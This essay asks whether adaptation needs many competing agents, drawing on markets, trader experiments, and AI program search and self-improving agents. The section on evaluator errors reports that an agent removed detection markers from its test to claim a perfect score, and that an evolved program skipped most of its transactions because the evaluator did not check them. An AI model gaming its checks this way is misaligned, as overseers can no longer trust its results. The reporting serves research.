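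If firms that become more productive no longer grow as much as they used to, the slope in Price's selection term is flatter, and selection changes the economy less for the same differences between firms. The Productivity Institute reports that those differences have widened in Britain since 2007, which could partly make up for a flatter slope. But wide differences may also persist because weak firms aren't losing ground to strong ones. *Declining business dynamism and illusive allocative efficiency*, a summary by Equitable Growth, reports that in America after 2000, jobs and output moved less towards productive firms and net entry also contributed less.

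The timing of earlier booms suggests that new firms contribute to productivity growth. Lucia Foster, Cheryl Grim and colleagues found that, in American industries, a surge of new firms tended to come first, followed by wider differences in productivity between firms and then faster productivity growth. The pattern was clearest in high-tech industries. We would expect this order if new firms tried many things and what worked then spread. But we can't tell from the timing whether it spread because the best firms grew or because other firms copied them.

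### How much comes from replacement

By the estimate least affected by data errors, about two thirds of multifactor productivity growth in American manufacturing in the 1970s and 1980s came from changes within plants, and a third came from reallocation and net entry. Part of that third probably came from new plants learning after they opened. In Japan, changes inside firms accounted for an even larger share until about 2015. In American retailing in the 1990s, however, nearly all productivity growth came from the replacement of some shops by others. I therefore expect established businesses to produce most of the improvement in many industries, but retailing is too large an exception for this to be a general rule.

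A large within term also doesn't mean that the firms would have improved without rivals. Some of the practices they adopted came from rivals, and the threat of closure may have made them willing to change. For example, James Schmitz's *What Determines Productivity?* (2005) describes how output per worker in the American and Canadian iron ore mines around the Great Lakes had changed little before the 1980s. Then cheap Brazilian ore began to compete for their customers, and by the end of the decade output per worker had doubled. Most of the gain came from changes in work practices at the mines. The five-term method would record these changes as growth within the mines, even though competition from Brazil prompted them.

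## How markets adapt through prices and learning traders

The managers of the Great Lakes iron ore mines could tell from what their customers would now pay that their costs had become too high, without knowing anything about mining in Brazil. Firms respond to many changes in this way without anybody going out of business, and much of a market's adaptation may therefore not come from selection among firms.

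### Prices and scattered knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a planner who knew every resource, technique and preference in an economy would face a purely logical problem of optimisation. But nobody has all this knowledge. Much of it concerns particular times and places, such as an idle machine, a half-empty ship or surplus stock that could cover a late delivery. Statistics can't convey it, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality.

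Hayek's example is a shortage of tin. Suppose five manufacturers each use a tonne a month and would pay at most $50,000, $42,000, $34,000, $26,000 and $18,000 for it, respectively. The mines supply four tonnes, so the price settles between $18,000 and $26,000, and the first four manufacturers buy. Then a mine floods and supply falls to three tonnes. The four bid against one another until the price passes $26,000, the most the fourth manufacturer, a can maker, would pay, and it switches to aluminium.

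The can maker doesn't have to know about the flood, and would do the same if the price had risen because somebody found a new use for tin. The three remaining tonnes go to uses worth $126,000. If an official who knew nothing about the four firms allocated the tonnes by lottery, they would go to uses worth $114,000 on average.

In this example, no firm has closed or copied another. The bidding has only sorted existing uses of tin, so by itself it produces nothing new. In a 1968 lecture, "Competition as a Discovery Procedure", Hayek argued that competition also uncovers facts that none of the participants had. In a passage quoted by AIER, an American free-market institute, he said competition would be "a highly wasteful method of securing adjustment to these facts" if everybody already knew what economic theory takes as given. For instance, the can maker may never have tested how thin a coating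 of tin its cans need until tin became expensive. Trying thinner coatings and keeping the ones that work is variation, selection and retention, but the can maker can do all of it inside one factory.

Hayek accepted that a single mind with all the information could conceivably reach the same solution as the market. A computer could allocate the tin if the manufacturers told it the truth about their needs, but a manufacturer that expected a ration would have a reason to exaggerate them. Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, cites Leonid Hurwicz's 1972 argument that traders can also gain by hiding the truth from an idealised auctioneer. The economy therefore needs many agents in this case because they hold the facts, not because finding a price requires many agents.

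Prices can also mislead. The economists Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi, whom AIER discusses, give asset bubbles as an example. If people buy tin just because its price is rising, the price is no longer a good guide to how scarce tin is.

### Traders who bid at random

Shyam Sunder and Dhananjay Gode found that a market can work surprisingly well even if its traders don't respond to anything, whereas Hayek assumed that people respond sensibly to prices.

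In 1989 Sunder was teaching a course on program trading. The students first traded by hand, then wrote programs to trade for them, and asked to compete against a program of his. He and Gode wrote a single line of code and ran a market with 12 copies of it. Each seller asked a random price between its cost and $200, and each buyer bid a random price between zero and the value it placed on the good. The results were so close to the human market's that the two spent months looking for bugs.

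These markets were double auctions, in which buyers call out bids and sellers call out asking prices. A new bid must beat the best one so far, and a trade takes place when a bid and an asking price meet. *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) compared business students with programs that made random offers, using five different sets of values and costs. Some of the programs were constrained so that they could never make an offer that would lose them money. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) reports that efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders realised, was close to 99 per cent for both the students and the constrained programs. The unconstrained programs managed about 90 per cent or less, and their prices didn't converge.

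*On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand* (Brewer, Huang and colleagues, 1999) describes a market that helps to explain the high efficiency. Six buyers value the good at 140, 125, 110, 95, 80 and 65, and six sellers have costs of 30, 35, 40, 45, 50 and 55. If they trade with one another, their gains total 360. A seventh buyer, who values the good at 50, and a seventh seller, with a cost of 60, should stay out.

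Buyers with high values tend to trade early because they draw their random bids from a wider range. If the traders leave in order, the first price can be anywhere from 30 to 140, but the last must be between 55 and 65. Mistaken trades reduce the total gain only slightly, since the traders most likely to make them are close to the margin. Even if the seventh buyer and seventh seller both trade, the total gain falls only from 360 to 350.

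As Sunder says, the random traders have "no memory, no learning, no natural selection", but their bids undergo something like selection. The bids vary at random, a better one replaces a worse one, and the best stands until it leads to a trade. The auction provides the retention, as the notebook did for the baker. In Gode and Sunder's version, however, each trade cancelled all remaining offers, so nothing accumulated from one trade to the next.

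### How far rules can replace intelligence

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that the ban on loss-making offers isn't a market rule. An exchange can check whether a buyer has enough money, but not what the good is worth to her. Only the trader can refuse a loss-making deal, so the constraint is a modest form of rationality. They are right, but the experiment still shows how little rationality a market needs to be efficient.

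Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that the random traders' prices converged. These traders have no memory of earlier trading, so their prices swing as widely on the tenth day as on the first. The median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people. Gjerstad and Shachat got 1.74 from programs that used past offers to estimate how likely other traders were to accept each price, so a little learning was enough to steady the prices.

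Random traders also do worse in less favourable markets. In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten showed that random traders' average price can differ a lot from the equilibrium price when supply and demand aren't symmetrical. To test what happens when eager traders don't leave, Brewer and colleagues gave each value or cost to somebody else as soon as a buyer or seller had used it up. Prices still converged among people, but not among random traders.

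Cancelling old offers also matters. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008), in *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, simulated 200 random traders. Average efficiency was 91 per cent when each trade cleared all outstanding offers, which gave their owners another chance to bid, but only 50 per cent when offers stayed in place and each trader had a single turn. Clearing the offers some of the time could also be enough for high efficiency.

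Many interacting traders can share out goods well without learning and without anyone being driven out of the market, if they refuse bad deals and get several chances to trade. This supports the interaction claim more than the operating claim, but only for sharing out existing goods.

### When accurate traders gain wealth

Selection works more directly in financial markets, because traders with good forecasts take money from traders with bad ones. If this continues, prices should come to reflect the good forecasts. Economists call this the market selection hypothesis. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) distinguish selection from two other ways a market can predict well. Prices can average out traders' different beliefs, and traders can learn from prices what others know.

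Suppose traders bet repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 55 per cent of the time. One trader knows this and owns 10 per cent of the wealth, while the others think the coin is fair. Everyone splits their money between heads and tails in proportion to their beliefs. The price of a ticket that pays $1 on heads is then the average belief, weighted by wealth:

0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.505

When the coin lands heads, a trader's new share of the wealth is

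old share × belief in heads / price

For the accurate trader, that is 0.1 × 0.55 / 0.505, or 10.9 per cent. This is Bayes' rule with wealth in place of probability, so the trader's wealth grows as slowly as the belief in a biased coin did. This is selection even if nobody goes bankrupt, because beliefs differ, traders with better beliefs gain a larger share of the wealth, and they carry that wealth into later bets.

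Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, and Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved much more general versions. In their survey *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) give the main conditions:

- Markets are complete, which means that traders can bet on every possible outcome.
- All traders are equally patient, so they give future spending the same weight relative to present spending.
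- The economy's total resources stay within fixed limits.

If some traders have correct beliefs, only traders with correct beliefs keep a lasting share of the economy, though they don't need to hold those beliefs from the start. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Learning in Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, find that a trader who uses Bayes' rule on a finite list of models can survive alongside traders who already know the truth if the list includes the true model.

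Patience can outweigh accuracy. In Blume and Easley's model, the traders who last are those with the highest value of

ln β − [p ln(p/b) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − b))]

where p is the true chance of heads, b is the trader's belief, and β measures patience. In the coin market, β is also the share of wealth that a trader reinvests each round. The term in brackets is the penalty for being wrong. It is zero for the accurate trader and 0.005 for someone who thinks the coin is fair. But if the accurate trader reinvests 95 per cent and the mistaken one 96 per cent, the scores are −0.051 and −0.046. The mistaken trader eventually owns almost everything, and the price settles at the wrong odds.

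Selection can also fail when markets are incomplete. If optimists push up the price of a share and accurate traders have no suitable way to bet against them, the accurate traders may sensibly spend more now and save less, so their share of the wealth shrinks. Kogan, Ross and colleagues found that the market selection hypothesis holds if either total resources or traders' relative risk aversion has an upper limit, but that economists can't extend it much further.

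When no trader is right, selection can make the price less accurate. Suppose two traders have equal wealth, and one puts the chance of heads at 50 per cent while the other puts it at 62. The price starts at 56 cents, close to the true chance of 55 per cent. Since 50 is a better estimate than 62, the first trader gradually takes the second one's money and the price falls to 50 cents. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the general point that selecting the most accurate trader removes the benefit of averaging opposite errors.

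### Traders who change their minds

Traders also drop strategies that stop working and copy ones that seem to work. Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, made this the basis of the "adaptive markets hypothesis" in 2004. He argued that traders rely on rules of thumb that they improve by trial and error. A market's efficiency therefore depends on how many traders compete in it, how much profit is available and how recently conditions have changed.

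Lo supported this with American stock returns from 1871 to 2003. The correlation between one month's return and the next should be close to zero in an efficient market, but it rose and fell over the decades. By this measure, the market was more efficient at times in the 1950s than in the early 1990s.

Better evidence that traders learn comes from *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* by David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016), which examines 97 published patterns that seemed to predict stock returns. Profits from trading on these patterns were 26 per cent lower in the years just after the original data ended, and 58 per cent lower after publication. Chance findings might explain the first drop, but the further fall suggests that investors read the research and acted on it, which they can do without anyone going out of business.

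The weakness of Lo's hypothesis is that it excludes very little. It is compatible with rising, falling and stable market efficiency, and it doesn't predict how fast a profitable pattern should disappear.

Economists have also built models of learning traders. In *Sources of Artificial Intelligence*, Sargent (2023) recalls that standard models bothered the economist Jasmina Arifovic because they assumed people knew how the economy worked without explaining how they had learned it. Arifovic modelled that learning with genetic algorithms, which keep a set of candidate rules, copy the successful ones, recombine their parts and add random changes.

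In a 1994 paper, Arifovic applied this method to firms that must decide how much to produce before they know the price. If such firms expect last year's price, they may produce too much one year and too little the next, and the swings may keep growing. Arifovic's simulated firms settled at the equilibrium even in conditions where expecting last year's price would cause those growing swings. They also matched several features of human behaviour in experiments better than three other learning models.

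When people learn by selecting among rules, the candidate rules can belong to different firms that copy one another, or they can all be ideas that one firm is considering. *An Illustration of the Essential Difference between Individual and Social Learning* (Vriend, 2000) showed that this difference can change the result. When firms in the model copied their most profitable rivals, they produced as much as a perfectly competitive industry would. When each firm learned only from its own results, they produced less and earned more.

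This happens because the firms face something like a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that produces more lowers the price for everybody, but it sells more than its rivals at that price, so it looks like the one to copy. A firm that compares only its own past results can see that the extra output reduced its profit. A genetic algorithm that fits market data is therefore weak evidence for selection among traders, unless other evidence shows whether the rules compete between traders or within each one.

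### When language models trade with one another

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now replace human traders in these experiments. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated a double auction that the economist Vernon Smith had run with people in 1962. The 11 buyers and 11 sellers each knew only their own value or cost, and the equilibrium price was $2.00. The researchers ran each market ten times, with five rounds of trading each time, and all the traders in a market used the same model. The table shows the spread of prices around the equilibrium as a percentage of the equilibrium price.

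| Traders | Trades in round 5 | Price spread, rounds 1 and 5 | Efficiency, rounds 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (1962) | 6 | 11.8%, 3.5% | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | 27.6%, 11.7% | 79%, 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 20.1%, 15.6% | 47%, 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 24.7%, 28.1% | 83%, 72% |

None of the AI markets converged as well as the human one. The smallest model did best among them, although the experiment wasn't a proper test of model size. The main problem was haggling, with most improved offers beating the previous one by only a cent. GPT-5.4 traders rarely accepted an offer until the gap between buyers and sellers had almost closed, and many rounds ended before that happened. Each round had a limit of 300 turns, and Struski and colleagues acknowledge that a higher limit might have produced more trades.

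Gode and Sunder's random traders reached higher efficiency than the AI market, perhaps because they made large jumps. The comparison is rough, since the AI market left its best offers standing after a trade and the rules on time differed. But it suggests that traders who are better at protecting their own profit can make a market less efficient.

The haggling also makes collusion harder to detect. Researchers have treated high prices and one-cent price cuts as signs that AI sellers are colluding. Struski and colleagues point out that AI traders may show both signs without colluding.

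Experiments have given mixed results on whether AI traders produce asset bubbles as people do. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models mostly priced an asset near its known value, where people typically produce a bubble and a crash. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, by contrast, Ouyang and Sui (2026) found that AI traders expected recent price trends to continue and tended to sell winning investments while holding on to losing ones. Their markets also reproduced patterns from human bubble experiments. Changing the traders' instructions made the bubbles much larger or smaller, so neither result is likely to hold for AI traders in general.

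A market does not seem to need different kinds of trader. Sunder's 12 traders were also copies of one program, but their offers varied because the program chose at random. Copies of a language model may vary much less. The 2025 bubble experiment and *Can Generative AI Agents Behave like Humans?* (Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, 2025) both found less variety in trading strategies among language models than among people. One impatient trader might have broken the deadlock among the GPT-5.4 traders, but Struski and colleagues reported no markets that mixed models.

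Shared errors are a bigger concern. Suppose 100 traders estimate a share's value, and each is typically wrong by $10. If their errors are independent, the average estimate is typically wrong by only $1. If each pair of traders' errors has a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically wrong by about $7, and adding more traders barely helps. Selection can't correct an error that every trader makes, because there is no better-informed trader to gain wealth from the others. Copies of one model can still pool information if each has different information, as the buyers and sellers did in Struski and colleagues' market. But if they all receive the same news and instructions, a thousand copies may provide little more information than one.

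## Whether AI search needs a population

An AI system doesn't need rivals in order to improve by trial and error. It can change itself, test the changes and keep the ones that help, as the baker does with recipes. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare this kind of search with natural selection. (Andrew Lo is the finance professor behind the adaptive markets hypothesis.) Their model covers three ways in which a population might recover after its environment changes:

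- Darwinian evolution: individuals inherit fixed behaviour, and selection changes how common each type is.
- Lamarckian evolution: individuals also learn, and their offspring inherit what they learned.
- Agent-directed evolution: individuals also generate variants of themselves, test them and pass on the best.

### Growth regret and three speeds

Suppose a plant's seeds can sprout early or late, and each year's weather kills either all the early ones or all the late ones. Early seeds survive in a fraction p of years, and a fraction f of a lineage's seeds sprout early. Over many years, the lineage grows fastest if f equals p. If p were high, a lineage that made only early seeds would do better in most years, but it would die out the first time the weather killed the early seeds.

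Lo and Zhao define growth regret as the expected growth, on a logarithmic scale, that a lineage loses in each generation by using f instead of p:

R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This is also the penalty for mistaken beliefs in Blume and Easley's market, because a trader who splits money between heads and tails has the same problem as a plant that splits its seeds.

If early seeds used to survive in half of all years and now survive in 80 per cent, a lineage that still makes half its seeds early has a growth regret of 0.193. A lineage that already makes 80 per cent of its seeds early has no growth regret, so it typically grows about 21 per cent faster per generation than the first.

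The adaptation rate measures how quickly the whole population's regret shrinks in the long run. At a rate of κ, regret is multiplied by e^(−κ) in a typical generation.

| Mechanism | Adaptation rate | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 2Δ | 0.39 |
| Selection and inherited learning | −2 ln(1 − λ) | 0.71 |
| Selection, learning and search | −2 ln(1 − λ) + 2G | 4.9 |

Δ is the old lineage's regret, which is 0.193. λ is the share of the remaining gap in behaviour that learning closes each generation, here 30 per cent. G is the gain from testing n variants and keeping the best. On an easy problem, where one variant can close anything up to the whole gap, G is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, or about 2.08 for four variants. In a typical generation, regret falls by about a third with selection alone, by half with learning and by more than 99 per cent with four variants.

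Selection also takes time to make the better type common. If one plant in a million has it at first, it takes about 72 generations (ln(1,000,000)/0.193) to reach around half the population. If no plant has it, selection can't spread it, because the model has no mutation to produce it. Learning doesn't have this delay, since the old lineage changes its own behaviour.

### What search puts inside one lineage

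In this model, once individuals can learn, the old lineage would reach the best behaviour even if it had no rivals. But each lineage still consists of many plants, which lets it spread its seeds over both kinds of year, so the model doesn't show that a single plant could do the same.

Search brings variation, selection and retention back inside the lineage, since its variants differ, an evaluator picks the best, and the next generation starts from that one. The learning step needs none of these. It moves behaviour a fixed fraction of the way to the target, much as gradient descent follows a slope.

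Choosing among variants also accounts for only part of the rise from 0.71 to 4.9. A single variant, which leaves nothing to choose from, already raises the rate to 2.71, and picking the best of four adds the remaining 2.17. One variant helps so much because Lo and Zhao assume that every attempt moves in the right direction and only the distance varies, whereas most random changes to a working program would break it.

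More variants always help in the model, but often not by much. If each can close at most half of the remaining gap, four variants give a rate of 1.75, and the rate can't exceed 2.10 however many are tested. On the easy problem, if testing a variant takes as many resources as a round of learning, testing one per generation uses the fewest resources overall. If it takes a tenth as many, the best number is five. A developer who cares only about speed and can test variants in parallel should test as many as possible.

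### When the evaluator is wrong

Lo and Zhao also assume at first that the evaluator ranks the variants correctly, then prove results for an evaluator with the wrong target. Suppose it favours variants that make close to 70 per cent of their seeds early, when 80 per cent would be best. Regret measured against the evaluator's target still shrinks at a rate of 4.9, but regret measured by actual growth settles at 0.026, and adding variants only makes the lineage reach the wrong target sooner.

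A rival lineage is useful again here. If some plants still make 80 per cent of their seeds early, they eventually outgrow the others, because the evaluator's opinion doesn't affect the weather. But their advantage is now so small that a type that starts at one in a million would need about 540 generations to catch up, compared with 72 before.

Real systems have found such errors. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. Lo and Zhao recount that one of its agents was supposed to stop making false claims about having used a tool, but got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect those claims.

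In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) searched for a program that would schedule 100 database transactions as efficiently as possible. The best program scored more than four times as high as any earlier result by scheduling one transaction and skipping the other 99, because the evaluator did not check that every transaction was scheduled. This trick appeared in two of 40 independent runs of one search method, so an experimenter who made only a few runs would probably have missed it.

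### Searching for programs

Many AI systems now search for programs using methods modelled on evolution. The best known, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, keeps a population of programs. A language model rewrites some of the better ones, and separate code runs and scores the new versions (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in 20 per cent.

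The language model's changes are less blind than mutations. *EvoMaestro* (2026) calls them deliberate, because the model reads a program before changing it and can combine ideas from several programs. Many such systems divide their programs into "islands" that evolve separately, so that one early success doesn't take over the whole population.

Whether the population is responsible for the results is harder to establish. In DeepMind's own tests, AlphaEvolve did worse when the researchers gave the language model the same starting program every time instead of its earlier successes. But this change removed both retention and the population, so the result can't show which mattered.

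*DeltaEvolve* (2026) reports a more specific test in the AlphaEvolve framework, on problems from five fields. The language model saw the best earlier programs with their scores, the best programs without scores, or randomly chosen programs with scores. Choosing good programs mattered more than showing the scores. Selection therefore contributes to the search, although the best programs could all come from one line of descent.

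*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) gives evidence that retention helps. The task was to write programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity. Every method used the same language model and had 64 proposals in each of ten runs. The best result improved little after the first few proposals when the model wrote a new program each time, but results kept improving when it worked from earlier programs.

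On mathematical problems, however, simpler methods can do as well as evolutionary search. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve with two baselines, giving each method a budget of $20 per problem. The first baseline generates many programs independently and keeps the best. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine problems. The second prompts the language model with a random sample of earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of their scores, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

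ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so luck may have affected the comparison. The problems may also suit simple methods, because many of the programs do their own numerical search, and one good idea can produce a good solution without further evolution. Cheap search did worse where solutions have to build on each other. For example, in the problem of fitting as many spheres as possible around a central one in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, probably on a much larger budget, while the three $20 methods found 438 at most.

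The choice of problem statement mattered more than the choice of search method. On one problem, where lower scores are better, AlphaEvolve and all three cheaper methods lowered the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and all three methods they ran reached 0.3482. The evolving programs couldn't have made that change, because the researchers set the problem.

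A single line of descent can also set records. The system in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) keeps one champion program and calls a language model once per round to improve it. For $28, it broke ten records in a public list of the best known ways to pack circles. It had no population of programs and no islands, so it is a good counterexample to the claim that adaptation requires many agents. However, its first champion tried many starting arrangements of the circles each time it ran, so there was still plenty of trial and error within that program.

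### Many short runs or a few long ones

A fixed budget allows a few long searches or many short ones. Oved and colleagues compared the two using three evolutionary methods with the same language model. They ran each method 40 times on five tasks, with 200 steps per run and no interaction between runs.

The best number and length of runs depended on the method as well as the task. On a problem about running language models efficiently, with a limit of about 800 proposals, one method did best with four runs of 196 steps and another with 36 runs of 22 steps. Some searches stopped improving beyond a certain length, and starting a new run was then a better use of the remaining proposals.

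The number of runs also changed which method looked best. On a task about sending data cheaply between computing centres, the method with the lowest average score in a single run had the highest score when the researchers took the best of 40 runs. This is a reason to be cautious about any experiment that removes a population and then compares only single runs. These figures also don't compare a population with a single lineage, because each run could already draw on many programs.

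### Agents that rewrite themselves

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and the software around it, including its instructions and tools. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from its archive, let it edit a copy of its own software, and tested the result. The language model never changed. The best agent's success rate rose from 20 to 50 per cent on a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on a set of exercises in several programming languages.

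The system chose successful agents as parents more often, but every agent in the archive had some chance of being chosen. A version that always built on its latest agent did worse, which Zhang and colleagues treat as evidence that the archive helps. But that version kept each new agent even if it was worse than the one before. A fairer test of whether the search needs a population would keep a single agent and replace it only when a new version did better.

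In *The View from Nowhere*, Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026) used the archive both to choose parents and to suggest changes to agents. In an earlier system, Group-Evolving Agents, two parents share records of what they tried. Here, a language model compared the records of every agent that had attempted a task and used the patterns to suggest how one agent should change. On one task, ten of 17 attempts had ended without submitting any code, so the model suggested checking for an empty answer before stopping.

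Both methods started from the same agent, used the same language models and ran for ten generations with two new agents in each.

| | Starting agent | Group-Evolving Agents | Comparing the whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real software problems solved | 52.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| Programming exercises solved | 65.1% | 90.8% | 96.7% |
| Text processed, software problems | – | 2.98 billion tokens | 1.92 billion tokens |
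| Text processed, exercises | – | 0.99 billion tokens | 0.41 billion tokens |

(A token is a word or part of a word.) The better method used less computing, so extra computing can't explain why it did better.

On the programming exercises, agents reached a best score of 100 per cent when an additional round of analysis covered the whole population, and 91.7 per cent when it covered only the parents' records. Summarising every agent separately, without comparing them, helped no more than analysing the parents' records did. The additional round of analysis therefore doesn't explain the improvement either.

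This is good evidence that a population contains information its best member lacks. In Group-Evolving Agents, the best agent solved 70 per cent of the software problems used for the search, while 84 per cent were solved by at least one agent. But the comparison used saved records, so the other agents didn't have to be running at the time, and one experimenter who kept full notes could have held the same information. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for keeping many past attempts, including failures, than for having many agents at once.

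### Keeping one model and testing its successor

Training can also change the language model itself. In some systems, a model repeatedly writes its own practice questions and trains on them, and each new version replaces the old one. *Selection Is Not Learning* (Yang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested 96 such updates on questions with verified answers. Sixty of the updates did not make correct answers more likely.

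Their remedy, HeirCommit, is very close to the baker's rule. It tests the new model and the current one on fresh questions and keeps the new one only if it does better. The questions have to be fresh because a model that won an earlier comparison may partly have been lucky. Across three existing systems, 47 to 77 per cent of all updates were harmful or useless, compared with 13 to 16 per cent of those HeirCommit accepted.

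Yang and colleagues built this test into a larger method called EvoHeir. In each round, it trains two new versions of the current model and picks one of the three as a starting point. It then trains that model further on solutions that other versions found, and applies HeirCommit to the result. The table shows what happened when they removed one part at a time. Each score is an average over seven mathematics tests, after ten rounds with a small model that began at 25.81.

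| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 31.82 |
| No solutions from earlier rounds | 30.85 |
| No solutions from other lineages | 30.77 |
| No final test before replacing the model | 29.80 |

Removing the other lineages lowered the score by about one point, while removing the final test lowered it by two. These gaps are uncertain because there were only three runs of each, but they suggest that careful selection helped more here than a wider range of sources. Training four versions per round instead of two also made little difference.

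Most of Yang and colleagues' comparisons with rival systems use the same number of rounds, not the same amount of computing. In a separate comparison that used the same amount of computing, the complete method scored highest at its usual budget and above. At 80 per cent of that budget it scored lowest, because testing and extra training left too little computing for ordinary training.

Solutions from rejected models were still useful, as were the records of failed agents. With the number of solutions fixed at 64, the extra training added 0.73 points when the solutions came from the current round and earlier accepted rounds, and 1.39 points when they could also come from rejected rounds.

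### Merging models

Mating can combine useful mutations from different individuals. Engineers can do something similar by merging two language models, for example by averaging the numbers that training adjusted. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) tested when merging helps.

Merging worked well for models with complementary skills. Gilestro trained three copies of a small model, one each on list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic. The merged model answered 65 per cent of questions correctly across all three tasks, compared with 59 per cent for the best specialist. With a larger model, the figures were 87 and 81 per cent. But on harder tasks, averaging weakened each model's skill, and the merged model scored 41 per cent, no better than the best specialist. Keeping the three models separate and sending each question to the right one gave 50 per cent.

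The longer experiment tests more directly whether a population helps. Three lineages of a small language model each learned six skills, one per generation, in different orders. Gilestro varied the merging rule and ran each version three times.

| Rule | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Merge with another lineage every generation | 0.27 |
| Merge with an ancestor from three generations back | 0.66 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged model | 0.79 |
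| Never merge | 0.80 |
| One model learns all six skills alone | 0.80 |

The population finished no higher than the single model, even though its three lineages together did roughly three times as much training. Merging helped at first, when the other lineages had skills that a model lacked. The lineages that could refuse a merge started ahead of those that never merged, by 0.68 to 0.60, but by the end every lineage had learned all six skills. Replacing the worst lineage with a copy of the best after each generation didn't raise the final level much either. A population might have kept its lead if no model could have learned all six skills.

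Forced merging did so badly partly because the lineages had learned conflicting habits, such as answering a two-way question with "yes" or "no" in one case and "1" or "2" in another. An average of the two models must get at least one of these wrong. But these conflicts don't explain when the collapse came, because when Gilestro postponed the conflicting skills to the last two generations, accuracy began to collapse before those skills were introduced.

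### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The most striking result from a large group of AI agents is a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI announced in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, is whether a smooth flow can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite after a finite time. In the proposed solution, a breakdown happens when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

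According to OpenAI's account, which Lo and Zhao summarise, about 10,000 agents worked at the same time. They tried different approaches, shared what they found and built on the promising results. They reached the solution in about 88 hours and spent another 17 turning it into a proof that a computer could check.

That is about 880,000 hours of agents' work before the checking began. One agent working at the same speed would have needed about 100 years, assuming the work could be done in sequence. Using many agents therefore made the search practical, at least in the form it took. It is unclear whether the search needed so many, because nobody tried a team of a hundred or gave one agent the same total amount of computing.

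The run also had no comparison group of 10,000 agents working without contact, so we can't separate the effect of numbers from that of sharing. The combination lock example suggests that sharing mattered a great deal, since extra guessers add little if they keep nothing. A long proof requires building on earlier steps, but one agent with good notes can do that too, only more slowly.

### Markets and managers

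If many agents work together, either a central agent has to assign the work or the agents have to divide it among themselves. Hayek's argument suggests that a central agent will struggle when the others have information it lacks.

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) turned that argument into a working system in *Economy of Minds*. Its agents all use one language model but have different instructions, and each can do only part of a task. Agents that judge they can take the next step bid in an auction. The highest bidder acts, collects any reward and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. An agent can therefore earn money by leaving the task in a state that others will pay to continue from. Rich agents produce modified copies of themselves, while bankrupt ones are replaced.

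On a set of mathematics problems, this market of limited agents averaged 43.9 per cent, while a single agent with the same model and no such limits scored 51.9 per cent. The market's best run reached 57.0 per cent. On questions about company accounts, the market scored 60 per cent, compared with 45 for a single agent and 50 for a group that debated. However, the market had first adapted on 30 practice tasks, which may account for some of its lead over the single agent.

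Qi and colleagues argue that a central coordinator becomes a bottleneck as a team grows, because all information and decisions have to pass through it. But their main comparisons are with single agents, evolving agents and debates, so they don't show whether a market works better than a central coordinator.

The market also depended on rules that the researchers set from outside. When they raised the rent that agents pay to stay in the market, or changed the size of the rewards, its average score in mathematics fell from 43.9 per cent to between 39.0 and 41.8.

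### Copies that think alike

A team of AI agents often consists of copies of one model, which limits what its size can add. Gilestro gives a formula for the chance that at least one of N models has some rare ability. If each model has it with probability q, and the correlation between models is r, the chance is

rq + (1 − r)(1 − (1 − q)ᴺ)

Suppose each model has a 10 per cent chance of having a particular ability. The chance that at least one of ten independent models has it is 65 per cent. If the correlation between models is 0.9, the chance is only 16 per cent with ten models and 19 per cent with a thousand. Copies of a model can still try different things, because their output is partly random and they may receive different instructions. But if the model can't produce an idea, adding more copies won't help.

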